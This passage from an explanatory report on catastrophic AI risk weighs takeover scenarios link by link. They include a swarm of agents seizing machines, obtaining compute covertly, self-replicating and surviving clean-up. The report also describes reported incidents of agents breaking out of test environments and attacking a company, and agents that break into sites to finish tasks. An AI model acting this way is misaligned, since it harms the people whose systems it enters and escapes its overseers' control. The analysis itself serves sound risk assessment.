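But the result depends on each route having a 1 per cent chance. Suppose each route has four steps, such as an initiating event, the failure of a barrier, escalation and the failure of recovery. If each step has a 10 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, a route has a chance of one in 10,000, and the ten routes together have a chance of only about 0.1 per cent. It would take more than a thousand such routes to reach 10 per cent. For a four-step route to have a 1 per cent chance, each step would need a chance of about 32 per cent.

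An AI that can get past the first barrier may well get past the others, so each later step may be much more likely once the earlier ones have happened. If the first step has a 10 per cent chance and each of the next three then has a 90 per cent chance, the whole route has a chance of about 7 per cent, much more than the one in 10,000 that results from giving every step a 10 per cent chance. A sceptic who multiplies four small numbers as though the steps were unrelated may therefore greatly understate the risk.

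The routes may also share a requirement. A takeover through hacking, manipulation or engineered viruses seems to need an AI that is extremely capable and hostile to people. If all ten routes need such an AI, their combined probability cannot exceed the probability that one will exist.

| Assumptions about ten routes | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Each has a 1% chance, and they are independent | 9.6% |
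| Each has four steps, with a 10% chance at each step, and they are independent | 0.1% |
| Each has a 1% chance overall, but all need a condition with a 20% chance | 8.0% |
| Each has a 1% chance overall, but all need a condition with a 2% chance | 2.0% |

The last two rows assume that the routes are independent once the shared condition holds. In the last row, each route has a 50 per cent chance under that condition, so the condition almost guarantees a catastrophe, and adding an eleventh route would make almost no difference. Finding out how likely the condition is would be more useful.

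Ordinary accidents may have fewer conditions in common. A trading program and a hospital's software could fail for unrelated reasons, so the argument from many routes works quite well for the prediction that some AI system will cause a serious accident. It works less well for extinction, because every route must also overcome the same difficulty of killing people who live in very different places.

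### What happens when a warning becomes more detailed

The detailed story that critics ask for is less likely to come true than the general warning. AI cannot be more likely to cause a blackout through a hacked power company than to cause a blackout by any means. Yet detail often makes a story more convincing. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people in the coming year. They asked others about an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The second group gave higher estimates, although every such flood in California would also be a flood in North America.

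People who warn about AI have a respectable reason to avoid telling a story about how a catastrophe would happen. Listeners might find the story too persuasive, or they might reject the whole warning because of one silly detail, such as a robot army, that the warning did not depend on.

*Red teaming existential risk from AI* objects that most scenarios of doom depend on "compounding" assumptions. This is a good objection to confidence in any one scenario but a poor one to the general claim, because the total probability of catastrophe is at least as high as the probability of any single scenario. If there is a 0.5 per cent chance that hackers will cause a national blackout next year by attacking a power company, the chance of a national blackout is at least 0.5 per cent, and other causes could make it much higher.

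Giving a mechanism is also different from adding detail. A story becomes less probable when it specifies that the attack happens on a Tuesday in Ohio, but not when it explains why an attack on one company would affect its neighbours, if the original warning already assumed that it would. The explanation lets listeners judge a step they would otherwise have to take on trust. If the step turns out to be plausible, they should become more confident in the general warning, even though the particular story remains less likely than the warning.

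### Asking how humanity would survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the demand for a mechanism round and ask sceptics to explain how humanity would survive. They start from a simple argument, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that such systems will destroy humanity. Anyone who rejects it must believe one of four stories:

- Technical plateau: scientific difficulties prevent AI from becoming powerful enough.
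- Cultural plateau: people ban the research that would make it powerful enough.
- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: some powerful systems have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Cappelen and colleagues see serious obstacles to each of these stories, but humanity survives if any one of them comes true, so they calculate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each fails. If each story has a 50 per cent chance of coming true after the previous ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 per cent. An optimist who gives each story 90 per cent gets a one in 10,000 chance of destruction, while a pessimist who gives each 10 per cent gets about 66 per cent. A sceptic who thinks the two plateaus together have an 80 per cent chance must still be more than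 75 per cent confident in alignment or oversight to keep the risk below 5 per cent.

This is a useful challenge, because "AI will not destroy us" is also a prediction and often comes without a mechanism. But the method can produce an alarming number from ignorance alone. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* observes that governments do not worry much about alien invasion. Someone could say that humanity will survive aliens because none are close enough, none will come, they will be friendly, or people will defeat them. Giving each of these a 50 per cent chance also produces a 6.25 per cent risk of destruction, which nobody should believe. The figures for AI are better only to the extent that evidence supports them. Cappelen and colleagues do offer some evidence, such as the money and talent going into AI and the weakness of present alignment methods.

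Their model also leaves out the mechanism that critics had asked for, and a footnote sets aside the question of how AI would destroy humanity. Their calculation assumes that AI will succeed if all four stories fail, but a hostile AI might do terrible damage without killing everyone. If this fifth story had a 50 per cent chance of being true, the total risk would fall from 6.25 to about 3.1 per cent. They allow readers to add such stories but doubt that the additions would justify strong optimism.

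These estimates concern survival over a few thousand years, during which even very small yearly risks add up, so they cannot support a deadline like Hinton's.

The survival stories and the checkpoints argument both describe a series of barriers, any one of which could save humanity. The sceptics stress how many barriers there are, while Cappelen and colleagues stress that each could fail. Neither point is enough to establish how large the risk is, because the barriers may fail for the same reason. If competition prevents people from banning dangerous research, it may also prevent them from spending enough on oversight. Oversight could then be much less likely to work after a ban has failed than it is in general.

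### An accident that prevents a worse one

One of these survival stories includes an accident. Cappelen and colleagues think a ban on dangerous AI research is unlikely while people disagree about the danger and every developer fears that its rivals will continue. A bad accident could change that by convincing people that the danger is real and making it obvious what to ban.

The accident would have to be serious enough to persuade people, and more serious accidents are less likely to happen. It would also have to be clearly the fault of an AI system and hard to fix, since otherwise the developer would fix it and carry on. A near miss might be enough, and so might a fake accident staged by people who want a ban.

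Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the idea with an AI that could destroy a small city in 2030. A safety measure stops it, nobody is alarmed, and development continues until 2040, when a more powerful system gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. By preventing the first accident, the safety measure removed a warning that might have prevented the second. They conclude that safety researchers should also work on "accident leveraging", which means making it more likely that an accident or near miss leads to a ban. They add that this may be a reason to prefer laws that make companies pay for accidents over laws that require a licence before release.

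The historical support for this is weak. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that no accident has held back a technology for a thousand years. The accidents they cite, the Hindenburg and Three Mile Island, happened in industries that were already in decline.

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, points out in a reply that some dangers give no such warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks gradually reduced their cash reserves. As long as a bank in difficulty could borrow from others, its problems did not lead to stricter rules, so the system seemed sound until it was close to collapse. If AI weakens society gradually, as Kasirzadeh describes, there may be no accident that serves as a warning until it is too late.

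Vredenburgh also objects on moral grounds that a regulator who keeps safety rules weak in the hope of an instructive accident is using the accident's victims as a means to help other people. If regulators refuse to do this, humanity's survival depends on an accident that happens to be large enough to cause a ban and small enough to survive.

### Precaution without a mechanism

It may be sensible to prepare for a catastrophe even if nobody can say how it would happen. *The basic argument for AI safety* claims that urgent research and precautions would be justified even if there were only a 1 per cent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive. Better evidence might not arrive until the disaster has begun.

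Thorstad questions where the 1 per cent comes from. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post from December 2025, he calls this kind of argument the "nontrivial probability gambit". He thinks that giving even a 1 per cent probability to an initially implausible claim needs extensive argument. The calculations about ten routes support him, since apparently small changes in the assumptions lowered the total from 9.6 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

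Richards and colleagues compare the case for making extinction by AI a global priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the punishment for disbelief would be infinite. If a loss is infinitely bad, any nonzero chance of it outweighs every ordinary problem. The same reasoning could justify bombing data centres, which few AI researchers would support. It also gives no way to choose between precautions, since someone could claim that a ban on AI has a tiny chance of preventing a discovery that would have saved humanity.

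When the possible loss is finite, the cost of a precaution matters. Suppose a national blackout would cost $100 billion, and some measure would reduce its probability by a tenth. The measure is worth up to $100 million if the chance of a blackout is 1 per cent, and up to $1 million if it is 0.01 per cent. A $500,000 emergency exercise is worthwhile on either estimate, but a $50 million programme only on the higher one. People who disagree greatly about the risk can therefore agree on cheap precautions.

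*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* makes a related distinction between cautious predictions and cautious decisions. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many people said there was too little evidence that masks worked and did not suggest wearing them anyway, which was cautious as a prediction but not as a decision. Masks, however, were a cheap precaution against a known danger. Stopping AI research would be much more expensive, so it needs a better argument.

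Applying a formal rule such as the precautionary principle still requires judgement. Under this principle, decision-makers should avoid policies that have a significant chance of causing very serious harm. Vredenburgh explains that the result depends on whether they consider one decision or many. If each new AI system adds a 0.01 per cent risk of catastrophe, a regulator who looks at one system at a time may approve them all, but after 500 systems the total risk is about 5 per cent. The principle does not determine whether the regulator should assess the systems individually or together.

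Precautions can do harm too. Pierson and Gibert asked Thorstad about someone in 1930 who could see that new technologies would transform the world but not how. He replied that a wealthy American foundation of the time that withheld food from hungry people to help future generations might well have spent the money on eugenics. The foundation could not have worked out what to do from good intentions and a vague sense of danger.

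The safest measures are therefore those that help whatever the cause. A power company that keeps enough trained staff to run its grid by hand can recover more quickly whether its AI agent made a mistake, withheld a warning or obeyed a saboteur. Vredenburgh recommends monitoring and stress tests, in which central banks check whether banks could withstand a sudden shock. Governments could run similar tests on hospitals or payment systems that depend on AI. Thorstad mentions scenario planning and other methods that governments use when they cannot assign reliable probabilities. With these methods, governments try to find a plan that works tolerably well in many possible futures.

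Richards and colleagues, who criticize the extinction argument, still think everyone can agree to keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. Justifying that precaution requires knowing what the weapons could do, but not why the AI might fail.

None of these measures would stop a superintelligence that was determined to kill everyone. The case for measures against that danger depends much more on the mechanism. For example, Richards and colleagues say that limits on publishing AI models make sense if the danger is an autonomous AI that spreads across networks, but could also reduce transparency and strengthen monopolies. A government would need to know how likely that route is before deciding whether the limits would do more good than harm.

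## Causal chains written out and tested link by link

Before anyone can judge how likely a route to catastrophe is, someone has to write it down. Even people who are very worried about AI find this hard. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic over its approach to safety, said it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to *How AI could put humanity at risk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

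It is possible, however. The same article describes a 2025 report in which researchers at RAND, an American research institute, asked whether AI could cause the use of nuclear weapons. They concluded that strict safeguards in the systems that control the weapons currently prevent this. That could change if governments made AI part of the decision to launch, or if an AI system gained access without permission. The researchers identified a barrier and two events that would weaken it, so an official who knows a country's launch procedures could check whether either event has happened.

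### Seven dimensions and six pathways

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Ze Shen Chin of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, tries to do the same for six risks. They are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, a sudden loss of control to a superintelligence, a gradual loss of control, environmental damage from data centres, and war resulting from an AI race. Chin shares the critics' complaint that warnings about extinction rarely include the steps that would lead to it.

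Chin describes each risk along seven dimensions:

- Intent: whether anyone means to cause the harm.
- Competency: whether the AI succeeds at something people do not want or fails at something they do want.
- Entity: whether the risk comes from humans, AI or both.
- Polarity: whether one agent causes the harm or several do by interacting.
- Linearity: whether the causes form a simple line or include feedback and cascades.
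- Reach: whether the harm falls mainly on those involved or spills over to outsiders.
- Order: whether the harm is a direct effect or follows from an earlier one, as when mass unemployment leads to political unrest.

The answers help people choose precautions. A company can check who its customers are if the harm is intentional, but investigating earlier failures is more useful if it is unintentional.

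Some of the answers are debatable. Chin describes the competency of gradual loss of control as "variable" in one place and "competent" in another. Chin also classifies the reach of a biological attack as "internalized", which should mean that the harm falls mainly on those directly involved. That seems wrong for a pandemic, since most of its victims would have had nothing to do with the attack.

In the second half of the method, the pathway, Chin identifies a hazard, an event and a consequence for each risk, then draws a flowchart of the steps between them. In the biological example, the hazard is an AI tool for biological design, also useful for medical research. A malicious person uses it to help make and release a dangerous agent, and many people die. The flowchart shows where precautions could go. Developers could limit what the tool can do, and health services could prepare to contain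 an outbreak.

Chin compares this pathway to the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the sender had expert knowledge and sophisticated laboratory equipment. The fear is that AI could let people with less expertise and simpler equipment do something similar. The comparison supports the steps from a malicious person to a release, but not the step from a release to a catastrophe, because anthrax does not normally spread from person to person.

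The pathway for sudden loss of control is the least developed. A superintelligent AI makes biological weapons and drones, and humanity dies out. Chin takes this from a work of fiction and admits that some readers will find it unrealistic. People who worry about this risk mostly want to prevent such an AI from existing, or to make sure it shares human aims, so they spend less time on what it would do. Chin's historical parallel is the 1973 coup in Chile, which shows how quickly a government can lose control, but the Chilean army already had soldiers and weapons.

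Chin assigns no probabilities and says that each flowchart represents only one scenario. The flowcharts show what each route requires, but a reader can't tell from them which route is most likely or which precautions are worth taking.

### How engineers draw a disaster

Engineers have more developed methods for writing out and testing causal chains. In the early 1960s, Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree to study the Minuteman missile's launch controls. A fault tree starts with a loss and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

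Suppose a power company fears that its AI agent will burn out a transmission line. The line burns out only if the agent sends too much current and an automatic limiter also fails. If the agent makes such an error in one year out of 100, the limiter fails one time in 1,000, and the two faults are unrelated, the chance of a burnt-out line is one in 100,000 a year. But if the agent can also change the limiter's settings, one error might cause both faults. The chance could then be almost one in 100 a year, nearly a thousand times the estimate that overlooked this connection.

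An event tree works in the other direction, starting with an initiating event and branching at each barrier. When a power line fails, the neighbouring lines might carry its load nine times out of ten. When they cannot, operators might prevent a wider failure four times out of five by cutting off one district. A failed line would then black out a district 8 per cent of the time and a whole region 2 per cent of the time. An event tree comes closer to supporting a warning about scale because it gives a probability for each size of loss, though it includes only the branches that somebody thought of.

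Both methods work best when engineers know how often the parts fail, but even then the totals can mislead. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a large study that used both kinds of tree to estimate the risk from reactors. Reviewers found that it had understated the uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later, through the kinds of minor fault and operator error that the study had identified as important sources of risk. The study's causal chains were more useful than its final figures. Most steps in an AI catastrophe have no failure records, so the methods can probably provide useful chains at best, without reliable estimates of the total risk.

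System-theoretic process analysis, which Leveson developed from her work on safety as control, does not use probabilities. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who controls what. They then ask when it would be dangerous to omit each command, give it in the wrong circumstances or at the wrong moment, or continue it for too long or stop it too soon. For the grid agent, they would find that raising the current is dangerous when a line is worn, and that the agent cannot detect the wear. A fault tree might miss this because no part has failed. Chin recommends the method for risks that involve feedback. However, it produces a long list of dangers without ranking them, so a company that cannot afford every repair still has to guess which ones matter most.

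### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to put numbers on a chain that ends in existential catastrophe. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he first circulated in 2021, he set out six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|
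| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands what power would let it do | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| AI that does not seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% |
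| This leaves nearly all of humanity permanently without power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

His argument was much better than a bare warning, because a critic could say which premise had been given too high a probability. But its reviewers still disagreed. Thorstad put the risk at 0.00002 per cent, while Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that regards AI as extremely dangerous, put it at more than 77 per cent, almost four million times as high.

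How people divide up the argument can also change the result. Someone who gives a premise 40 per cent might give 50 per cent to each of three parts of it when asked about them separately, and so end up with 12.5 per cent without having learned anything new about AI.

Most of what this report calls a mechanism falls under Carlsmith's premise about humanity losing power. He discusses ways AI systems might gain power, but he does not calculate his 40 per cent estimate from them. That estimate covers the failure of every remaining barrier, which is the part critics most want explained.

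### Risk models for the newest systems

Since 2025, more researchers have tried to write out causal chains for frontier AI, the most capable models. The European Union has encouraged this. Chin notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines risk modelling as specifying the pathways through which a model's risks might materialise.

Much of the published work measures what models can do, which is only the beginning of a causal chain. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) updates a 2025 report that assessed seven areas of risk, including cyberattacks, deception and self-replication, in which an AI copies itself to other computers. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues), a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into the abilities it would require and tests those. Such tests replace guesses about a model's abilities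 with measurements, but they do not measure how well real companies would defend themselves or how much a successful attack would cost.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the French non-profit SaferAI tried to cover the whole chain by building nine models of AI-assisted attacks. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm caused by a successful attack. Experts estimated how these quantities would change as AI systems scored better on tests of hacking skill, and the researchers combined the estimates using simulations.

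This design is sensible and makes every assumption visible. But the link between a test score and a real attacker's success is still a judgement. Simulations can show how widely the experts' guesses vary, but they can't correct a mistake that all the experts share.

### A swarm that takes over the internet

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the first author of the 2016 paper that defined AI accidents, recently made a claim specific enough to examine in this way. Over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei responded with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on AI companies to slow down. He worried that a swarm like this one might, 6 to 12 months later, be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says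 AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). A botnet is a network of computers that someone controls without their owners' permission.

The essay appeared on 12 September 2026, so the period he meant runs from March to September 2027. He wrote about what a swarm could be capable of, without predicting that it will happen. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he also had in mind agents with "a similar level of misalignment" to those that had attacked Hugging Face.

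Amodei's claim doesn't fit any of Chin's six risks very well. Chin treats a cyberattack as one agent's intentional act, whereas Amodei describes many agents carrying out an attack that no human wants.

Amodei gave few details of how the takeover would happen. Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that people can invent any number of science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how the concept would become reality (Sabin, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, 2026).

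The missing causal chain can be outlined. For a disaster of this kind to happen, agents must act outside their task, gain access to a great many machines, and have enough computing power to run on. The resulting botnet must survive people's attempts to remove it, and the damage must reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of the experts who commented on Amodei's claim addressed only one or two of these links.

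### Agents that act outside their task

The summer's incidents are direct evidence that agents sometimes break out of their test environments, but experts disagree about why. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said the agents did what their training had rewarded, including communicating with one another, and that the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne also blamed negligence and did not think a super-capable AI had gone rogue. Both were quoted in *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026), an Associated Press report in Business Standard. Sabin adds that OpenAI had turned off the agents' safety classifiers for the test. These are programs that block dangerous activity.

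Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, thinks an AI can cause chaos without planning to. An AI told to collect data may break into websites to get more, and one told to test security may do so by breaking it, he told CBS News for *Could AI really take over the internet?*.

Despite their apparent disagreement, Vardi and Misra both describe agents that pursue their assigned task in a way their developers should have prevented. That behavior is enough to explain an initiating event, but it is less clear that it explains a persistent botnet. An agent that breaks into a computer to get a better test score has little reason to stay there after the test. To persist, it would need a goal with no natural end, or it would have to keep working because it was never told to stop. Researchers could test this safely by checking whether agents in a sealed network keep expanding their access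 after finishing their task.

### Access to many machines

Misra's main objection is that the internet is a network of networks, with routers from many manufacturers and many different operating systems. "There is no central switch to flip and no single operating system to compromise," he told CBS News. He also pointed out that its designers built it to survive the loss of any part. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, and that it would be more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice.

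These objections are strong against a literal takeover but weaker against a swarm that controls only part of the internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. The CrowdStrike failure supports his claim, since it did worldwide damage through less than 1 per cent of Windows computers. Having many kinds of routers gives little protection if thousands of hospitals depend on the same program.

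AI might also make diversity a weaker defence. An ordinary worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, follows fixed instructions and may stop when it meets an unfamiliar system. UA.News' *Autonomous AI Could Spread Over the Internet* (2026) explains that an AI model could in theory work out what kind of device it had reached and adapt. But the model would still need a way in, and a well-maintained device may not have one. According to Business Standard, large companies can improve their defences against such attacks, but schools, hospitals and water systems may need years to do so.

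### Computing power to run on

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, calls the idea of AI spreading from country to country "completely unrealistic" because the best current models need huge data centres just to run and few places could host them. He told CBS News that the necessary chips are scarce and that AI agents would need human help to get much more computing power. Kevin Hamlen, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Texas at Dallas, thinks the same shortage limits criminals who want to use AI.

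Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, compared a swarm with an ordinary botnet, which costs its owner very little to run. A swarm that uses a commercial model depends on a company that can monitor it and cut it off, while one that uses an open model, which anyone can download, still needs someone to pay for the computing. "Either way it's a clear leash we've never had on a botnet," he told Sabin. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* adds that experts think copying a model of hundreds of gigabytes across a company's network would probably look suspicious.

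Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, suggests that an AI system could get computing power from a cloud company, either by paying for it or by using computing power that other people pay for without knowing the system is there. "They can't unplug you," he said, according to Business Standard.

This is a good answer to the claim that agents would need to own a data centre, but it goes too far. A cloud company can cut off a customer as easily as an AI company can, if it notices. Renting also doesn't increase the world's supply of chips, so a very large swarm would compete for them with paying customers, who might well complain.

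On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published an article about AI that spreads itself. The company's researchers ran a small Google model on 15 Android television boxes, each of which held part of the model. The boxes cost about $55 each, according to UA.News, or roughly $825 in total. The test showed that a model can run on poor hardware if it is spread over enough devices.

The researchers also tested whether models could copy themselves without human help. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could perform many of the necessary tasks but struggled to complete the whole sequence. Gupta reported in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns* (2026) that GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Anthropic projected that small models would be able to do so by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at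 their historical rate.

The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* (2026) describes the television boxes and the self-copying as one successful test, but the other accounts describe them as separate results. A weak model ran on cheap devices, and stronger models copied themselves in an easy network. The difference is important because a botnet of cheap devices would need one model to do both, on devices with their normal protection.

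Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the article an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). He is right that running a small model on cheap televisions is not a crisis. But Thickstun's objection depends on a swarm needing the best models, and Anthropic's experiments give a reason to doubt that it would. The experiments don't show whether a model small enough to spread this way would be capable of great harm.

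Estimates for this link also go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the success rate of leading models in self-replication tests by Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, rose from 6 to 81 per cent in one year. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, comparing such test environments to "soft jelly". The rapid improvement is therefore better evidence than the 81 per cent figure, which may be much too high for a monitored network.

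### Surviving the clean-up

Anthropic argues that self-spreading AI would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. In one run of Palisade's experiments, an agent that started in the United States left working copies in Canada, Finland and India, so authorities in several countries would have had to cooperate to remove it. Misra's point that the internet is designed to keep working after losing any of its parts supports the opposing side here, because the same design lets a botnet keep working after losing some of its machines.

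Whether the botnet lasts depends on whether it spreads faster than people remove it. Suppose, for illustration, that each captured machine leads to the capture of one more every ten days. If owners take an average of five days to clean a machine, each one captures half a machine on average before it is cleaned, and the botnet dies out. If they take twenty days, each captures two, and the botnet grows. Gupta reports that Anthropic expects self-copying AI to spread slowly and to rely on insecure devices. Slow spread gives people more time to remove it, but the owner of a cheap television box may never check it.

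Older malware shows that a botnet can survive for years without AI and without causing a catastrophe. The Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers from 2008 onwards, and researchers were still finding it on hundreds of thousands of computers a decade later. Yet its makers did little with it, and most people never noticed.

### Damage in the hundreds of billions

No cyberattack has come close to causing the $200 billion of damage Amodei described. Many experts consider NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, the most destructive attack so far, and the US government estimated that it cost about $10 billion, a twentieth as much. The world economy produces a little over $300 billion of goods and services a day, so a $200 billion loss would be like losing a tenth of the world's output for about six days.

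The number of machines in a botnet is a poor guide to the damage it can do, because the easiest machines to capture are often the least important. A million broken television boxes would matter far less than the failure of a few major payment systems. To do serious damage, a swarm that began on cheap devices would therefore have to spread to much better protected ones. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said that slow replicators would be a sign of faster ones to come, able to break into better protected machines. That may be right, but the prediction needs its own evidence.

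Several experts think agents could do serious harm without controlling the whole internet. Madduluri said swarms could cause "many billions in damage today". Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti told Sabin that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could be very disruptive. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that agents could paralyse the internet, accepts that they might cut off one region by attacking a power station. These comments support the claim that agents could cause billions of dollars in losses or a regional failure, but they don't explain how losses would reach hundreds of billions.

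Matt Chessen, a technical expert at RAND, told CBS News that AI "will figure out how to get its way, and we don't know how". This repeats the chess argument, which cannot replace evidence about computing power or access.

Vardi gives the better defence of Amodei's general concern. He said a larger version of the summer's attack "doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster", and that his main worry is an industrial disaster caused by an AI that nobody can control. This answers Misra, but only by replacing the claim that AI would take over the internet with a smaller one.

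### Which link matters most

Two hypothetical people, one sceptical and one worried, estimate the chance that all five links will hold by September 2027. The figures below are invented, and each is conditional on the earlier links having held.

| Link | Sceptic | Worried person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents act outside their task and keep going | 50% | 95% | 1.9 |
| They gain access to millions of machines | 20% | 80% | 4 |
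| They have enough computing power | 2% | 60% | 30 |
| The botnet survives the clean-up | 10% | 70% | 7 |
| The damage is at least $100 billion | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| All five | 0.0002% | 6.4% | about 32,000 |

The sceptic's answer is one in 500,000, and the worried person's is about one in 16. Computing power contributes most to the gap. If the sceptic accepted the worried person's figure for that link alone, her total would become thirty times as large, whereas accepting his figure for how agents behave would less than double it. On these numbers, another incident of agents misbehaving would do little to settle the argument, but a good test of whether small models can spread through ordinary networks could do a lot.

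Suppose the sceptic is persuaded by Anthropic's article and raises her figure for computing power from 2 to 20 per cent. Her total rises to 0.002 per cent, or one in 50,000, which is still very low. She should also reconsider the later links, because a botnet of cheap devices would be harder to clean up but less able to do expensive damage. If she triples her figure for survival and divides her figure for damage by three, the two changes cancel out.

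Vardi's smaller disaster has a shorter causal chain. Agents could do $5 billion of damage, roughly what the CrowdStrike failure cost the largest American companies, while running on their developer's computers. They would not need to find other computing power or survive a clean-up. If the sceptic gives agents with wide access a 30 per cent chance of causing that much damage, and the worried person gives them 80 per cent, their estimates for the whole chain are 3 per cent and about 61 per cent. They still disagree, but by a factor of 20 instead of 32,000. Even a 3 per cent chance gives the sceptic a good reason to want developers to isolate their agents properly.

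Nobody yet has the evidence to replace the invented figures with real ones. Geo News reported that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the likelihood of AI spreading itself is unknown: "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". Still, people can check some of the links before any disaster happens. They can check Anthropic's projection for small models at the end of 2026, more than two months before the earliest date in Amodei's claim. If small models still cannot copy themselves from start to finish by then, even in simplified tests, the worried person should lower his figure for computing power. If they can, the sceptic will need a better reason to keep her figure at 2 per cent.

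## Experiments on whether AI failures look like accidents

The experts who discussed Amodei's swarm accepted that agents sometimes act outside their assigned task, but they disagreed about why. The reason affects every later step. An agent with a wrong aim will probably pursue it again, and may look for ways around whatever stops it. Only an agent that has lost track of its task resembles a technician who turns the wrong valve, because it will probably do something different next time and has no particular reason to defeat a barrier.

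Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, now a researcher at Anthropic, argued that fears of misalignment usually assume a "supercoherent" AI, one whose every action serves a single goal. He doubted this assumption because humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet and are still "a hot mess" (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023). According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, he already thought something like industrial accidents was more likely than a takeover by one misaligned system.

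Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, tested this idea with a set of experiments in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). The work came out of an Anthropic fellowship programme.

### Steady errors and erratic errors

Hägele and colleagues gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from the scatter:

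incoherence = variance ÷ error

It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistakes every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no steady tendency at all.

Suppose two systems each get 40 per cent of their answers wrong. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0.

The steady system always fails the same 40 questions out of 100. Its average score on each of them is 0, one point too low, so its squared bias there is 1. Its squared bias averages 0.4 over all 100 questions. Its variance is 0 because it never changes an answer, so its incoherence is 0 ÷ 0.4 = 0.

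The erratic system has a 40 per cent chance of failing each attempt at any question. Its average score on each question is 0.6, which is 0.4 too low, so its squared bias is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The total error is again 0.4, but the incoherence is 0.24 ÷ 0.4 = 0.6.

When answers are scored as right or wrong, a system's incoherence is the chance that it would succeed if it retried one of its failures, picked at random. The erratic system would succeed 60 per cent of the time, and the steady system never would.

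Hägele and colleagues used this version for programming tasks, where each score records whether the code passed a test. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here y is the correct answer, f is the model's probabilities on one attempt, and f̄ is the normalised geometric mean of those probabilities over all attempts. D(y‖f̄) replaces squared bias, and the average of D(f̄‖f) is the variance.

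### Results by length, difficulty and size

The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which have up to 32 billion parameters. They were among the most capable available in the summer of 2025, though companies have since released much stronger ones. The models answered difficult science questions (GPQA) and general-knowledge questions (MMLU), fixed bugs in real software (SWE-bench), and answered questions about safety, such as how they would respond to a shutdown. Hägele and colleagues also trained some tiny models of their own for a mathematical task.

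| What changed | What happened to incoherence |
|---|---|
| Longer reasoning or more actions, across different questions | It rose for all the models, on every type of task |
| Longer reasoning than usual on the same question | It rose sharply, while accuracy barely changed |
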